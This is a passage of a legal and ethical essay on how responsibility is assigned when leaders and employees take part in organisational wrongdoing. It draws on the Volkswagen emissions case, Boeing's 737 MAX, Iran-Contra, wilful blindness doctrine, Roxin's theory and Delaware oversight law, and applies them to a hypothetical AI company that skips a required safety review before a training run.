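In 2006 Volkswagen engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not meet stricter American emissions limits while also satisfying the company's other requirements. They designed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced the car's emissions during them. Emissions on the road were far higher. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen agreed to when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, some engineers objected in 2006 and took the matter to a senior supervisor, who decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get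 caught. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two other supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used.

James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. His lawyer portrayed him as a loyal employee, not the mastermind. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, more than prosecutors had requested.

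Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, helped to mislead regulators in 2015. He wrote to Judge Cox that he felt misused by his own company, and that managers and an in-house lawyer had approved the script he followed at a meeting with a Californian official. In December 2017 Cox fined him $400,000 and sentenced him to seven years in prison, a longer sentence than Liang received for helping to create the software. Cox considered Schmidt a key conspirator who had seen the cover-up as a chance to advance his career. Even if managers approved the script, Schmidt knew it was misleading and could have refused to use it.

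In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and another defendant to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences, and the defendants could still appeal.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until September 2015, denies wrongdoing. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Braunschweig began in September 2024 but stopped within weeks, after he had an accident at home, and had produced no verdict by mid-2025. Liang and Schmidt received American prison sentences partly because prosecutors could reach them. Liang lived in California, and the FBI arrested Schmidt in Florida. Their sentences do not show that they were the two people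 most to blame, or that Winterkorn knew what his engineers knew.

### Mark Forkner's acquittal

A company can also have an incentive to blame an employee who did not know the full facts. Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the regulators who decided what training its pilots needed. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. During development, Boeing had expanded MCAS to work at low speeds too. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about this change, and prosecutors later charged Forkner with fraud.

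The prosecutors had a 2016 message in which Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He sent it after MCAS had behaved unexpectedly in a simulator. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and that Boeing and the government were using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict means that the prosecutors had not proved their case, which does not establish that he was a scapegoat.

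The policy officer in the worked case has a similar defence if the manager said the review had taken place, because a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. But an officer who later learns the truth should correct the statement, because the regulator is still relying on it. The case is also a reason to find out who informed the officer before blaming the person whose name is on the letter.

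### "Someone else would have done it"

An engineer who did know may say that refusing would have been pointless because a colleague would have started the run. Thompson objects that every replacement could say the same. The prediction may also be wrong, because few people may have the necessary skills, and in a covert programme each replacement is another person who might refuse or tell the reviewers.

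Even when the prediction is right, it shows only that a refusal would not have prevented the harm. Tesch's lawyer told the court that other firms could have supplied Auschwitz. He was questioning whether Tesch's gas had killed anyone. The point would have been a poor moral excuse, because if Tesch knowingly supplied gas for murder, a competitor's willingness to do the same does not matter.

A better version of the argument is that the replacement would have been worse. Repairing the sandbox or warning the reviewers could be a good reason for an engineer to stay on the project, but only if the engineer then does so. An engineer who enters the false name and tells nobody has behaved no better than the replacement would have.

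### "My part made no difference"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Dividing the theft differently hardly seems to make the bandits innocent.

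In his 1996 dissertation, *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz argued that our usual ways of assigning responsibility miss people who contribute only marginally to serious collective harms. As Skerker explains Kutz's view, people are accountable because they intend to take part in what the group does, even if their own contribution changes nothing. A man who eagerly joins a massacre is therefore complicit even if his gun jams. Knowing more and having a larger effect can make him more accountable.

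Kutz extends this to employees who do not know what their company is doing, arguing that because they benefit from cooperating with others, they accept the risk that the group will do something wrong. Skerker objects that this would blame an accountant for a corrupt deal that was not visible in the figures, and that people could avoid blame only by never joining a group. He would blame employees only if they intended to contribute to the particular act. He agrees with the philosopher Tracy Isaacs that employees who learn of a wrong become culpable if they keep contributing to it instead of resigning.

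Skerker's position seems fairer to people who could not have known, while Kutz gives a good answer to those who knew but thought their part too small to matter. An engineer who starts the run knowing the review is missing is in the second group. Refusing might delay the run by only a day, but the manager would have to find another engineer and explain why the project needed a false name.

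## Plausible deniability and wilful blindness

The executive in the worked case said only that the schedule must hold. If the board asks her about the missing review, she can say she never knew about it. This may be true, either because her staff kept it from her or because she arranged not to find out. Plausible deniability is an arrangement that lets a leader credibly deny knowing about or ordering an act. American officials developed it for secret operations abroad. The main legal response is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as if they had known it.

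### From NSC 10/2 to the Church Committee

On 18 June 1948 the National Security Council, which brings together the president's senior foreign policy and defence officials, issued directive NSC 10/2, ordering the CIA to conduct covert operations such as propaganda, sabotage and support for underground resistance groups. The directive, quoted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, required the CIA to plan these operations so that the government's responsibility was not evident to "unauthorized persons", and so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if anyone uncovered them.

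The directive implied that some people were authorised to know about the operations. The diplomat George Kennan noted in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Kennan)* that the CIA's director had to ensure, through representatives of the secretaries of state and defence, that the operations were consistent with American foreign and military policy. At this stage the aim was to mislead other countries, not the president or his cabinet.

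In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that officials had extended plausible deniability to their own superiors. According to the committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, subordinates did not fully inform their superiors, so that the superiors could deny operations. The group of senior officials that approved covert operations also served as a "circuit breaker", which spared presidents from having to consider them.

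The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) examined American involvement in plots against five foreign leaders. Its *Findings and Conclusions* chapter states that American officials started plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but leaves open whether a president had ordered them. The evidence allowed a "reasonable inference" that President Eisenhower had authorised the plot against Lumumba, but it was too ambiguous for a firm finding. The head of the CIA's clandestine operations had clearly approved the plots against Castro, and the agency's director, Allen Dulles, probably had too. The committee could not tell whether a president had given an order and hidden it, or whether the CIA had acted without one.

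Much of the confusion came from officials' vague language, and whether an order included murder depended largely on who received it. Richard Helms, who took over clandestine operations in 1962, testified that the CIA "had been asked to get rid of Castro" and that nobody had limited the means. John McCone, the CIA's director at the time, wrote that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" meant replacing the Cuban government. Helms's assistant said it had never occurred to him that such language authorised a killing. In 1970, President Nixon pressed Helms just as hard to keep Salvador Allende from taking office in Chile. Helms did not treat this as permission to kill anyone, because he had already decided that the CIA would not do that while he was director.

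The Church Committee blamed both CIA officials and their superiors. The officials had hidden the assassination plots or described them misleadingly, and the superiors had neither ruled out assassination nor asked enough questions. In 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, received documents about the CIA's "dirty business" against Castro involving the gangster Sam Giancana. The committee found no evidence that either man asked what this meant, and called their failure to ask a dereliction of duty. A year later, CIA officials told Kennedy about an earlier attempt on Castro's life but not that the plotting continued. By their account, he was annoyed that nobody had consulted him, not that they had tried to kill Castro.

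The senators did not have all the evidence, because several important witnesses had died and the CIA withheld records about General René Schneider, the Chilean army commander whom coup plotters killed in 1970. According to the National Security Archive (2025), those records would have revealed that the CIA paid the killers $35,000 in "hush money" to help them flee.

### Poindexter's testimony

In 1985 and 1986, President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the profit to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had cut off military aid to the rebels. Reagan had approved the arms sales but said he did not know that money from them had gone to the Contras.

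President Reagan's national security adviser, Vice Admiral John Poindexter, told Congress in July 1987 that he had approved the diversion of money from Iranian arms sales to the Nicaraguan Contras. In the transcript published by Brown University, he says that he "made a very deliberate decision not to ask the President", to insulate Reagan and give him "some future deniability". For about nine months he discussed the decision only with Oliver North, the officer who ran the operation. Poindexter was convinced that Reagan would have approved. Arthur Liman, a lawyer for the investigation, asked whether the president should have had the choice, given how much the matter could damage him. Poindexter replied that he had not thought of that at the time.

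Lee Hamilton, the chairman of the House committee, answered that Poindexter had denied Reagan probably the most fateful decision of his presidency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Hamilton View* (1987). Hamilton also complained that Reagan had made many false statements because he lacked information, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Members Scold Poindexter* reports. A lack of information can explain only some of those statements, because Reagan also told the public that the United States had not traded arms for hostages, although he had approved the sales himself.

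Poindexter made a different argument at his own trial. According to the prosecutors' account, the Office of the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, he tried to convince the jury that Reagan had approved his actions, and obtained seven hours of videotaped testimony from the former president. In April 1990 the jury convicted him of five felonies, all concerning obstruction and false statements. An appeals court overturned the convictions because Congress had given him immunity for his testimony. His two positions do not strictly conflict, since Reagan could have approved what Poindexter told Congress without knowing about the diversion. But they show that a leader cannot count on a subordinate to keep accepting the blame.

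*Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) gives the majority's view that if Reagan did not know what his advisers were doing, "he should have", and that he had created or tolerated an environment in which they were certain they were carrying out his policies. Eight Republicans dissented and accepted Reagan's explanation that the affair involved only "mistakes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*.

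### How leaders stay uninformed

One of several techniques these cases share is setting a vague goal. Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul" and left them to work out how. Leaders have to delegate, so a vague goal is not suspicious in itself, but it lets a leader say afterwards that staff were not supposed to use the means they chose.

Officials also avoided writing things down, and spoke indirectly even in private. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations before Helms, testified that he and a colleague had told Dulles "circumlocutiously" about the plot to have gangsters kill Castro. Bissell assumed Dulles had told the president in the same way. The Church Committee pointed out that this method requires a leader to understand the hint well enough to approve the plan, but not so well that he can't later deny knowing about it.

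Intermediaries put more distance between the leader and the act. The CIA used gangsters, and North used a private network run by a retired general and a businessman, which had its own planes and Swiss bank accounts. Intermediaries can also take the blame. North testified that the CIA's director, William Casey, had proposed a "fall guy" plan, in which North and, if necessary, Poindexter would accept responsibility.

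Limiting who receives information excludes people who might object. Poindexter set up a computer channel so that he and North could exchange messages without other staff screening them. In 1970 Nixon told the CIA to keep its efforts against Allende from the committee that normally approved covert operations.

Finally, the leader puts no decision in writing. North's operation for the Contras had no presidential finding. John Ehrlichman, by contrast, approved the Fielding break-in in writing.

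The worked case has most of these features. The executive stated a goal aloud, a vice-president interpreted it, the false project name kept the reviewers uninformed, and the case description includes no written decision by her. But the same pattern can arise in a busy company without anyone planning it. A change in her habits would be better evidence. If she usually received a summary of each safety review but told her staff shortly before this run to stop sending them, she would need to explain why.

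### Denial to outsiders and denial to overseers

Deniability can hide a state's role from outsiders or a leader's role from the people who oversee that leader. One can exist without the other. For example, a president can sign a finding authorising a covert operation, report it to the congressional intelligence committees and still deny the operation to a foreign government.

The case for deceiving outsiders is mainly diplomatic. A government that publicly admits to spying or sabotage may force its rival to respond, whereas a denial that nobody fully believes lets both sides carry on as before. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Nikita Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that Eisenhower had not known about the flight. Eisenhower accepted responsibility instead, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. We can't know whether a denial would have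 saved the summit, but it would have given Khrushchev a reason to stay.

This argument has a drawback in a democracy, because the government usually cannot mislead a foreign rival without also misleading its own voters. The argument also depends on the secret being kept. The Church Committee thought it naive to suppose that the United States could hide its part in something as large as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

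One reason for the second kind of denial is to protect the leader's office. A president speaks for the country, and a scandal that reaches the president can paralyse the government in a way that an adviser's resignation does not. Helms told the senators that he and his colleagues felt they "were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office". Companies have similar reasons to protect a chief executive whose departure would alarm investors.

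The objection to deniability is that it bypasses authorisation, which is supposed to make someone with the necessary power and a wider view consider an act before it happens. A leader who does not know about a plan cannot stop it. Poindexter's certainty that Reagan would have agreed is a poor substitute for asking him, because Poindexter was judging his own plan and had ruled out the one way to find out if he was wrong. Deniability also leaves a legislature or board unable to tell whether to replace the leader or the subordinates. The Church Committee added that officials are more likely to act recklessly if they believe nobody will learn of their decisions.

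This objection seems decisive against keeping leaders uninformed for their own protection. It has much less force against deceiving outsiders if the overseers know the truth. An AI company could therefore reasonably refuse to tell the press whether a classified run exists, but it would have no comparable reason to hide from its chief executive or board that the run had no safety review.

### The test for wilful blindness

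Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state responsible for Central America, claimed not to know about the official support for North's operation. He later said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". Whether deliberately avoiding questions counts as knowledge is an old question in criminal law.

The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in Tijuana offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell noticed a hidden compartment but did not look inside. It contained 110 pounds of marijuana. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug, reasoning that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable. Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented, objecting that the trial judge had not told the jury that it could convict only if Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car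 contained drugs, and that it had to acquit if he actually believed it did not.

The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha's customers sold the fryer in the United States, and SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing them to infringe, which requires knowledge of the infringement.

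The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if two things are true:

1. The defendant believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements. Justice Samuel Alito could see no reason for its president to hide the copying from the lawyer except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". The vote was eight to one. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented again. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the court should not use a patent case to extend the doctrine to criminal law.

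The test separates wilful blindness from the lesser mental states of negligence and recklessness. In Jewell's position, a driver who never wondered about the compartment would be negligent at most. A driver who thought it might contain drugs and took the risk would be reckless. A driver who was almost sure it contained drugs, and for that reason chose not to look, would be wilfully blind. The lower court in *Global-Tech* accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard as too close to recklessness.

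Kennedy is right that suspecting something is not the same as knowing it. But without the doctrine, a courier could avoid guilt by taking care not to look in the compartment, and would fare better than a less calculating courier who looked. The doctrine's two requirements limit the risk of punishing people who were merely careless. Under this test, Abrams's remark suggests that he avoided learning more, but it does not establish what he believed he would have learned.

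### Adding up what employees know

Under the Bank of New England ruling, a jury can combine what a company's employees know when no single employee knows enough. A customer had made 31 cash withdrawals above the $10,000 reporting threshold by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance because of it.

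The rule applies to the company because a company has no mind of its own, so a court can find its knowledge only in its employees. The rule cannot apply to an individual in the same way, because a court would then be punishing one person for what another knew.

Some courts, including the D.C. Circuit, have been wary of the rule in cases of deception. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government use the rule to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims, because this would make the knowledge requirement too loose. In a 1997 article, *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that later courts had misread the Bank of New England case, which they saw as being about a company that had avoided learning of its violations. The jury did have to find that the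 bank had acted wilfully, and the trial judge let jurors consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

The D.C. Circuit's caution seems right for offences of deception. The rule seems fairer for duties to report or conduct a review, because the company chose how to divide the work and can appoint someone to put the information together. But it does little to prevent deniability at the top. The developer in the worked case might be fined based on what its employees collectively knew, while the executive could still say that she knew nothing.

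### Three versions of the executive

Suppose a statute made it a crime to knowingly allow a training run without its required review. The worked case does not include enough facts to determine whether the executive would be guilty.

In the first version, she announced the schedule, asked nothing and never mentioned the review. If it did not occur to her that anyone would skip the review, she was at most negligent, and if she thought someone might, she was reckless. Neither is enough for this offence. Even if she thought it highly probable that someone would skip it, a prosecutor would have to argue that staying silent was a deliberate action. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a federal appeals court considered a landlord who had rented a house to gamblers and not asked what they did there. It held that a lack of curiosity was not enough, but accepted that people can avoid the truth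 by suppressing their curiosity through an effort of will. That would be very hard to prove against the executive, because her silence would look the same if she had suspected nothing.

She may still be morally at fault, because she could have found out with one question, and a senior executive's job includes making sure that a dangerous run is safe. The Church Committee held presidents to a similar standard when it said they should have known about the assassination plots even if their subordinates failed to tell them.

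In the second version, she interrupted when the vice-president began to explain a problem with the review, and said that she did not need the details. She deliberately avoided learning something, and the timing suggests that she had guessed what it was. A jury could reasonably find her wilfully blind. An innocent explanation is possible, since some executives stay out of safety reviews to avoid pressuring the reviewers, but an executive with that motive would still want to know whether the review had taken place.

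The case would be weaker if she had told her staff years earlier never to bring her safety problems. She might then have had no belief about this run, and the first part of the *Global-Tech* test would not be met. The test works better against someone who avoids confirming a particular suspicion at the last moment than against someone who has arranged never to be told. Morally, the standing instruction is probably worse, because it removes her supervision from every run.

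In the third version, she knew that a review takes ten working days but ordered the run to start in three, a target nobody could meet lawfully. If she expected her staff to obey, she was practically certain that there would be no review. That is ordinary knowledge, so the prosecutor would not need to prove wilful blindness. Her best defence would be that she had expected someone to object or miss the date, as people often do with ambitious targets. How she had treated staff who missed earlier deadlines would show whether to believe her. If she did not know how long a review takes, the first version would apply.

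Such a target can cause harm that nobody ordered. The Church Committee found that no American official had authorised Schneider's death, but that the White House had contributed to it by giving the CIA broad authority and an impractical task with unreasonably little time to do it.

The vice-president could have replied in writing that the date left no time for the review and asked whether to postpone the run. If the executive had then repeated that the schedule must hold, she could hardly have claimed not to know that this meant skipping the review.

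## When leaders answer for acts they did not perform

The executive in the worked case did not start the run, enter the false name or speak to the regulator, and the vice-president only sent an instruction. The law has four main ways of holding such leaders responsible. A court can treat a leader as having committed a crime through other people, or punish a superior for failing to control subordinates. It can also convict a company officer of an offence the officer had the power to prevent, or let shareholders sue directors and officers who ignored wrongdoing. They differ mainly in how much the leader must have known.

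### Committing a crime through other people

A manager who deceives the engineer could be convicted under subsection (b) of the United States Code's *Principals* (2011). Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if they had done it themselves, provided the act would be a federal offence if they or another person performed it directly.

The rule could also apply if the policy officer believes the manager's claim that the review took place and repeats it to a federal regulator. The manager may then be guilty of causing a false statement, although the officer is innocent. In *United States v. Curran* (1994), a businessman had employees donate to political candidates and secretly repaid the employees, so campaign treasurers unknowingly filed false reports. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained wilfulness to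 the jury. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew of the treasurers' duty to report, tried to frustrate it, and knew his conduct was unlawful.

It is harder to say that a leader acts "through" someone who knows what they are doing. Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, did not run the gas chambers, and the men who did were murderers themselves. The *Eichmann Judgement* (1961), which convicted him in Jerusalem, rejected the prosecution's argument that joining a conspiracy is enough to make someone guilty of every crime that follows from it. But it treated the extermination as a single operation, so anyone who knowingly took part was a principal offender, even if they worked in one sector and did not know how the others functioned. The judges compared this to two people who each forge part of a document.

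They also held that "the degree of responsibility increases" as one moves away from the killer towards the higher ranks of command. Responsibility presumably increases with rank rather than distance, since a clerk in Berlin was also far from the camps.

Eichmann's trial prompted the German legal scholar Claus Roxin to develop a theory of control over an organisation in 1963. Roxin (2006), in *El dominio de organizacion como forma independiente de autoria mediata*, gave four conditions under which a leader commits a crime through subordinates who are themselves fully responsible:

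- **Power of command.** The leader can give orders within the organisation and uses this power to bring about the crime. A concentration camp commandant qualifies even if he takes orders from above, so one chain can contain several such perpetrators.
- **An organisation outside the law.** The organisation need only be outside the law for the crimes in question. Much of East Germany's ordinary law was valid, but its practice of shooting people who tried to leave was not.
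- **Interchangeable subordinates.** If one person refuses, another will carry out the order.
- **Unusual readiness to commit the crime.** Members may want to conform, hope for promotion, fear losing their position, or think that someone else would do it anyway.

Critics reply that a person who freely chooses to kill is nobody's tool, so the leader must be an instigator or a joint perpetrator. Roxin answers that the leader's tool is the organisation as a whole. An instigator leaves the decision to the person they persuade, whereas the head of a criminal organisation makes the decision, and a subordinate's refusal would not usually save the victim. Roxin also rejects joint perpetration, because joint perpetrators act together and a leader may never have met the gunman.

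This answer is convincing for the death camps, but less so where a single subordinate could prevent the crime. Critics point out that an East German border guard could have shot at someone fleeing and missed on purpose. Roxin says guards also watched one another, so an escape through a guard's inaction would have been a breakdown of the system. *Reflections on Indirect (Co-)Perpetration through an Organization* (Orozco López and Silva Santaularia, 2022) finds serious shortcomings in Roxin's theory and in the ICC's version of it.

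### East Germany and Peru

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1994) took a similar approach to three members of East Germany's National Defence Council. The case concerned seven people who died after trying to cross the border between 1971 and 1989, five killed by mines and two shot by guards. The defendants had not laid the mines or fired the shots, but the defence minister could issue his yearly orders to the border troops only on the basis of the council's decisions. The defendants also received reports of the deaths. One had asked whether a new type of mine could fire hard rubber balls instead, but the country's leader, Erich Honecker, kept the lethal version.

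A lower court had convicted two of the men of instigating manslaughter and the third of aiding it. The BGH convicted all three as perpetrators. It held that leaders commit a crime through others if they knowingly exploit an organisation in which their contribution sets off a regular process leading to the crime, and if they want the result as the product of their own actions. The first two men's sentences stayed the same, because German law sets the same range of penalties for instigators and perpetrators. The third man's sentence for the killings rose from three and a half years to five. The BGH (1999) later applied the same reasoning to members of the Politburo, the ruling party's leadership.

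Peru's Supreme Court used Roxin's theory to convict a former president, Alberto Fujimori, for killings by an army death squad. The squad killed 15 people in the Barrios Altos district of Lima in 1991 and ten from La Cantuta University in 1992. According to the International Crimes Database, the court sentenced him to 25 years in prison in April 2009. *The Judgment Against Fujimori for Human Rights Violations* treats his control over "an organized apparatus of power" as the basis of his guilt. Prosecutors had no written order from him and relied on circumstantial evidence, so a leader who avoids written orders can still be convicted. JURIST's *Peru Supreme Court upholds Fujimori sentence* (2010) reports that the appeal judges upheld the sentence unanimously.

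### Can a business be such an organisation?

The BGH added in 1994 that its approach could also settle who is responsible for crimes in businesses. Armin Nack, one of the judges, later explained why in remarks quoted in *Der ökonomische Täterbegriff* (Rotsch 2007). The judges were thinking of a boss whose failing firm keeps ordering goods it cannot pay for. A court often cannot find out whether the employees who place the orders know about the firm's finances. Nack thought that what they knew should not matter, because "the boss was the fraudster". The judges did not require employees to be interchangeable, since the owner of a small firm depends on the people who know the business.

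German courts have since used this reasoning in cases about a veterinary practice, an investment fraud and a shipbuilding group. In another case, a lawyer had arranged for his staff to buy people's addresses from a public official. According to Rotsch, the BGH held that the lawyer might have committed bribery through his staff even for searches he had not specifically requested.

Roxin rejects this extension. He argues that most companies operate within the law and that an employee willing to commit a crime is hard to replace. Employees also risk prosecution and dismissal, so they are not unusually ready to break the law. He prefers a rule based on the manager's duty, like the German provision that punishes a senior official who induces or allows a subordinate's unlawful act. Rotsch objects that the judges have in effect invented a new kind of perpetrator, so they do not have to explain why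 traditional doctrine covers company bosses.

Roxin seems right about most AI companies, because few engineers can start a frontier training run, and one who refuses may stop it, at least for a while. But calling the vice-president an instigator instead of a perpetrator would make little practical difference, since American law also punishes an accomplice as a principal. The wider German rule matters more for leaders who give no specific order. Even that rule would not cover an executive who only wanted to keep to the schedule and did not know her staff would break the law to do it.

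### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. American prosecutors charged him with failing in his duty to control his troops, not with ordering the killings or knowing about them. He replied that he had not known about the killings and that American attacks had cut his communications.

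An American military commission sentenced Yamashita to death in December 1945. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the Army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that the United States was blaming Yamashita for disorganisation that American forces had worked to create. It remains unclear whether the commission thought that Yamashita must have known about the killings or that his ignorance did not matter.

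Later treaties defined the required state of mind. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) quotes, covers superiors who knew of a breach or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* has separate tests for military and civilian superiors. A civilian superior is responsible if all of the following are true:

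- Subordinates under the superior's effective authority and control committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, as a result of the superior's failure to control them properly.
- The superior knew about the crimes, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.
- The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.
- The superior failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

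A military commander can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they "should have known" about. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes the test for civilian superiors as "a higher standard". One reason for the difference is that commanders arm their subordinates and can discipline them at any hour, while a manager's control normally ends with the working day. The civilian test resembles wilful blindness, but it also covers a superior who already has a clear report and ignores it.

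The requirement to take reasonable measures can protect a leader who had limited power. In 2016 the ICC sentenced Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, to 18 years in prison for crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. They found, among other errors, that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops' conduct in another country.

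The most serious complaint about the military test is that a commander who was merely careless can be convicted of the same crime as people who meant to kill. German law avoids this by making negligent supervision a separate offence with a lower penalty. This seems fairer, because it punishes the commander's failure without equating it with murder.

Article 28, like Article 33, would not apply to the missing review, but the moral argument behind it still applies to AI companies. The Nuremberg judges did not accept orders as a full excuse for subordinates, and command responsibility similarly stops superiors from putting all the blame on the people below them.

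### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Some American statutes go further and allow a court to convict a manager who did not know about the offence. Joseph Dotterweich ran a firm in Buffalo that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs. Prosecutors charged him and the firm with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, and the jury convicted him but could not agree on the firm. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had placed the burden on people who stand "in responsible relation to a public danger" because customers cannot protect themselves.

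*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, but a second inspection found that the problem had continued. Park said he had consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the manager responsible was dealing with it. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six to three. It held that an officer is guilty if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and they did not do so.

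Delegating the work was therefore not enough, particularly after inspectors had warned Park of similar problems in a Philadelphia warehouse. But an officer may argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Once there is evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer could have prevented it.

This impossibility defence is narrow. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds were getting into a food warehouse while the company waited for materials to build a wire cage around the food. An appeals court rejected the defence because the company could have thought of the cage earlier. An executive who sets a deadline that leaves no time for a safety review could hardly argue that the deadline made the review impossible.

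Sending an executive to prison without proof of knowledge is a more serious step than fining one $250. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), Austin DeCoster and his son Peter pleaded guilty to selling adulterated eggs after a salmonella outbreak that sickened thousands of people. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge found that they had ignored poor conditions at their farms and sentenced each to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority stressed that the two men had been negligent, while the dissenting judge thought prison required proof of a guilty mind.

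The case for the doctrine is that executives choose to run a dangerous business, are paid well for it and can insist on good safety checks, whereas customers cannot inspect the eggs. Executives also gain nothing under it by staying uninformed. The objection is that people do not deserve prison for something they neither intended nor knew about, and that a conviction is weak evidence of how badly they behaved. A fine or a ban from running similar companies seems easier to justify without proof of fault. Prosecutors seeking prison should at least have to show negligence, as the evidence did in DeCoster's case.

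The doctrine comes from the federal food and drug law and a few other statutes that protect public welfare, and it does not apply to every offence by a company. The Clean Water Act, for example, expressly mentions responsible corporate officers, though it requires negligence or knowledge for most of its offences. The food and drug law could cover an AI model that a company sells as a medical device, but no such statute appears to cover the training of a frontier model. California's SB 53 imposes civil penalties on the developer, not criminal ones on its managers. Legislators would have to create an offence before a prosecutor could use the doctrine against the executive in the worked case.

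### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to watch for wrongdoing. In *Caremark* (1996), a healthcare company had paid about $250 million after investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about the company's legal compliance reaches them.

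Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore its reports. In either case, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job; negligence is not enough. Allen called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in company law to win.

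*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. Three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that contained listeria. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no routine for discussing the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream. A judge followed this reasoning in a 2021 case about Boeing's board, which had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

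The *McDonald's* case (2023) extended the directors' duty to officers. Shareholders accused the company's global head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must look for problems within their own area and report serious ones upwards. A chief executive's area is normally the whole company. The judge later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem.

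If a board never discusses safety, its ignorance may count as evidence against it. Shareholders can ask a Delaware court to let them inspect certain company records, and in *Marchand* they used the board's minutes to show that such discussions were missing. But a board that set up a sensible reporting system and then received false reports would have a good defence. The duty of oversight is also easiest to enforce where a company has broken the law. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for a business risk that turned out badly, so breaching a purely voluntary safety framework might not be enough to make them liable.

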